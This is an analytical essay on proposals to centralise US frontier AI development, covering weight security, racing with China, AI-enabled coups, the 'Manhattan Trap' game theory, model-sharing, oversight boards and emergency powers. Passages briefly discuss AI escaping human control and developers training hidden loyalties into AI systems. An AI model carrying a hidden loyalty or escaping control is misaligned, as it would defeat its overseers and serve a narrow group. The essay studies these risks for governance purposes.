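One project could be easier to protect than five. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and the highest should withstand the most capable states. Belfield (2024) said in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government project could use military networks and vet its staff.

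Forethought replies that the government could also give this protection to several companies, or require them to have it. A merged project would attract more determined attacks, and if it grew much larger than the separate companies, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects the weights would be harder to steal but China would try harder, and doesn't know which effect would be greater.

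A single project might also hurry less, because companies that fear losing to a less careful competitor have a reason to weaken their safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its own requirements if such a competitor overtook it. A project with no domestic rivals could set one standard for when to stop. But regulators could apply the same standard to several companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because developers look for faults in each other's models and publish research to appear more responsible.

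A single project could make the race with China more or less intense. Merging the American developers' compute might lengthen their lead and give them time to slow down later, but it might also push China to merge its own developers. There is some precedent for this kind of reaction. Stalin started a crash atomic bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and other governments expanded their computing research partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

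Forethought's conclusion depends on how likely and how bad the dangers are. Suppose a single project would cut the chance that AI escapes human control from 10 to 8 per cent, but raise the chance of a dictatorship from 3 to 6 per cent. The project would do more harm than good if the two outcomes were equally bad, but more good than harm if losing control were twice as bad. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent and says that many others put it higher. It also accepts that it may be wrong about how well governments could regulate or secure several companies. In its view, either arrangement run well would be much better than the other run badly.

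### Coups with fewer accomplices

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups by doing those people's work.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 50 people, the chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. People don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others, but the example shows how much harder a plot is to carry out when it needs many accomplices.

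Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state could openly insist on military AI that obeys only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers. A centralised project would make sole access easier and leave fewer outside experts to find a hidden loyalty.

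A coup also needs physical force and people who will accept the result. Armies still depend on human soldiers, and an AI model can't replace them by planning well. The argument therefore applies to systems more capable than today's, used together with automated weapons or officials who follow orders. Fewer projects would mean fewer groups of leaders who might attempt a coup, but the leaders of a single project would have no rivals with similar AI.

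Facial recognition has helped local police in China reduce unrest, which shows that AI can already strengthen a government against its own people. But this still relied on ordinary police forces, so it is only weak evidence that a small group could suppress unrest without them.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) defeats itself. That case assumes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

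If both assumptions hold, China would see a successful American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a great power would also be extremely dangerous to its own developers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to dominate their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back, as long as each could check that the other was doing so.

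The scores below are invented. They show how good each outcome is for a country that can either hold back or race.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because countries would prefer joint restraint but race when they don't trust each other enough. If winning alone scored 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and inspections would not help.

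The argument therefore depends on how likely a race is to end in disaster for the winner. Suppose a safe victory scores 6 and war, loss of control or dictatorship scores 0. If the chance of disaster is one in two, winning alone scores 3 on average, as in the table. If the chance is one in six, the average is 5 and there is no trap. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think the danger is serious, but nobody can estimate it well enough to say which of these cases governments face.

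The historical evidence on the danger of war is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. Governments have been much more reluctant to attack the programmes of countries that already have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a rival may not attack if it thinks it can still win the race. China may think so today, with its models about seven months behind. A centralised project that lengthened the lead could therefore make an attack or sabotage more likely.

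Their solution is less convincing. They expect a superintelligence project to look different enough from civilian AI for inspectors to recognise it. But today's developers use similar chips to serve customers and to train frontier models, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that forbidden calculations would leave no physical trace for inspectors to find in a data centre. Chips that could report or refuse certain work might solve this, but engineers would first have to develop them and install them in data centres.

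The two assumptions may also be wrong. If AI improves gradually and several countries stay close behind the leader, no one may gain a decisive advantage. That would reduce the danger of a preventive war, but also leave much less reason for a crash project.

### Making the project share its models

Forethought suggests that a centralised project could be limited to basic training and safety testing. It would have to share nearly state-of-the-art models with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. This has a similar aim to second sourcing, which kept military buyers from depending on a single chipmaker.

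The project's own managers could most easily undo the sharing of models with companies, by delaying releases or handing over weaker versions. If companies only connect to the project's computers, a manager can cut them off in minutes, but can't reliably recall weights that several companies already hold. Companies with the weights could keep selling the last version they received if the managers stopped sharing, and could sue if they had a contract. However, each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target.

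Sharing models would help customers more than it would limit the project's power. Forethought proposes a rule for a dominant private developer that could also apply to a government project. The developer would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with one-tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is the amount of compute used, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If it grows tenfold a year, competitors would be about a year behind. That is further behind than Chinese developers are now, and competitors might not be able to detect or resist misuse of the newest system.

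### Limits, boards and auditors

A law could limit what the project may do. Forethought's examples include bans on political lobbying, buying advertisements and investing in media companies. The 1956 settlement that kept the Bell System out of most other businesses shows that such limits can last for decades. But Bell was a private company, and the government, a court and other firms had reasons to enforce the limits on it. If the government ran the project, the executive would have to enforce the limits against itself.

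Congress could remove the limits by changing the law, and a president could weaken them sooner through a secret legal opinion. A court could stop the president only if somebody with the right to sue found out about the opinion. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to monitor them. Congress could avoid this problem by giving named outsiders, such as the companies that resell the models, an explicit right to sue.

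Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Developers would have to show the board that each major step was safe, and the riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. A separate audit team would check whether staff followed the rules. Employees could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.

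A president could undermine such a board by dismissing its members or leaving seats empty. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit government departments. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model. Congress could require the project by law to stop if the board can't meet. A president would then gain nothing by emptying the board, though somebody would still have to enforce the requirement.

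The board's remit would also be too narrow to prevent concentrated power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to decide whether a model is technically safe and leave decisions about strategic use to others. The proposal sets aside the wider problem of concentrated power. A model that perfectly obeyed one official could pass every safety test. To address this, the auditors would need authority to check whose orders the model follows and whether it refuses unlawful ones.

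### Giving other countries a vote

Belfield proposes a US-led public-private partnership with allied countries. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually, later absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single state or by the largest technology companies.

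The United States could undo the arrangement if it held most of the machines. It did something similar with nuclear weapons. In 1943 it agreed with Britain that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. After the war Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off most co-operation. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

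Allies would be safer if they held something the project needed. They could keep some of the data centres on their own territory, or supply equipment that the United States couldn't quickly replace, such as the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. They could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key so that three of five governments had to agree before anyone could unlock the model. But the host country could still seize machines that were already running an unlocked model.

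CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a popular model for shared AI research. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating in between. CERN is easy to share partly because particle collisions give no member much military or commercial power. An AI project that published all its results, as CERN must, would give up any lead it had.

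Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, is a closer comparison because its members shared something valuable. When it began in 1964, the United States held about 61 per cent of it through a company, Comsat, which also managed the satellites. Other countries accepted this as temporary. Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped each member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40 per cent.

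Intelsat's other members had bargaining power because an international satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and they controlled the stations in their own countries. The United States could have launched satellites alone but would have had few places to connect them to. A centralised AI project would not need foreign partners to run its models, so a voting limit would be easier to ignore. Intelsat's members could also change the organisation together, and in 2001 they turned it into a private company.

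### Emergency powers without an emergency

Governments often justify exceptional powers by citing a race, but the powers don't automatically end when the race does. The Defense Production Act began as a Korean War law. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that governments have used it in hundreds of ways, some less directly connected with defence. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

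In April 2026 Trump used the Defense Production Act to authorise loans and purchases for coal, oil, gas, electricity grids and other energy infrastructure. He relied on an energy emergency he had declared himself, and waived the usual requirements, such as notifying Congress and waiting before acting. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains that the Act lets a president waive these requirements by finding that a shortage would severely harm national defence.

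Officials could justify emergency powers whether the United States kept its AI lead or lost it. They could say that China was about to catch up and, if it did, that the country had to regain its lead. They would also control much of the secret evidence about who was ahead, and their agencies and contractors would stand to lose jobs and money if the powers ended.

Expiry dates help because they make a president's powers easier to end. Repealing a permanent power against the president's wishes requires a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of two-thirds. If a power expires by itself, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

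Congress can still renew powers out of habit. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave several surveillance powers an expiry date of 2005, and the last of them did not lapse until 2020. Legislators can also hide a renewal inside a large bill that nobody wants to defeat. Requiring a separate vote on each renewal would make renewals more visible, but a later Congress could drop that rule.

Even if the project's legal powers expired, its chips, staff and model weights would remain in the same hands. Private competitors might need years to rebuild, and Congress might renew the project simply because no alternative remained. For an expiry date to be useful, the law would have to specify who gets the chips and weights on that date and keep other developers in business until then.
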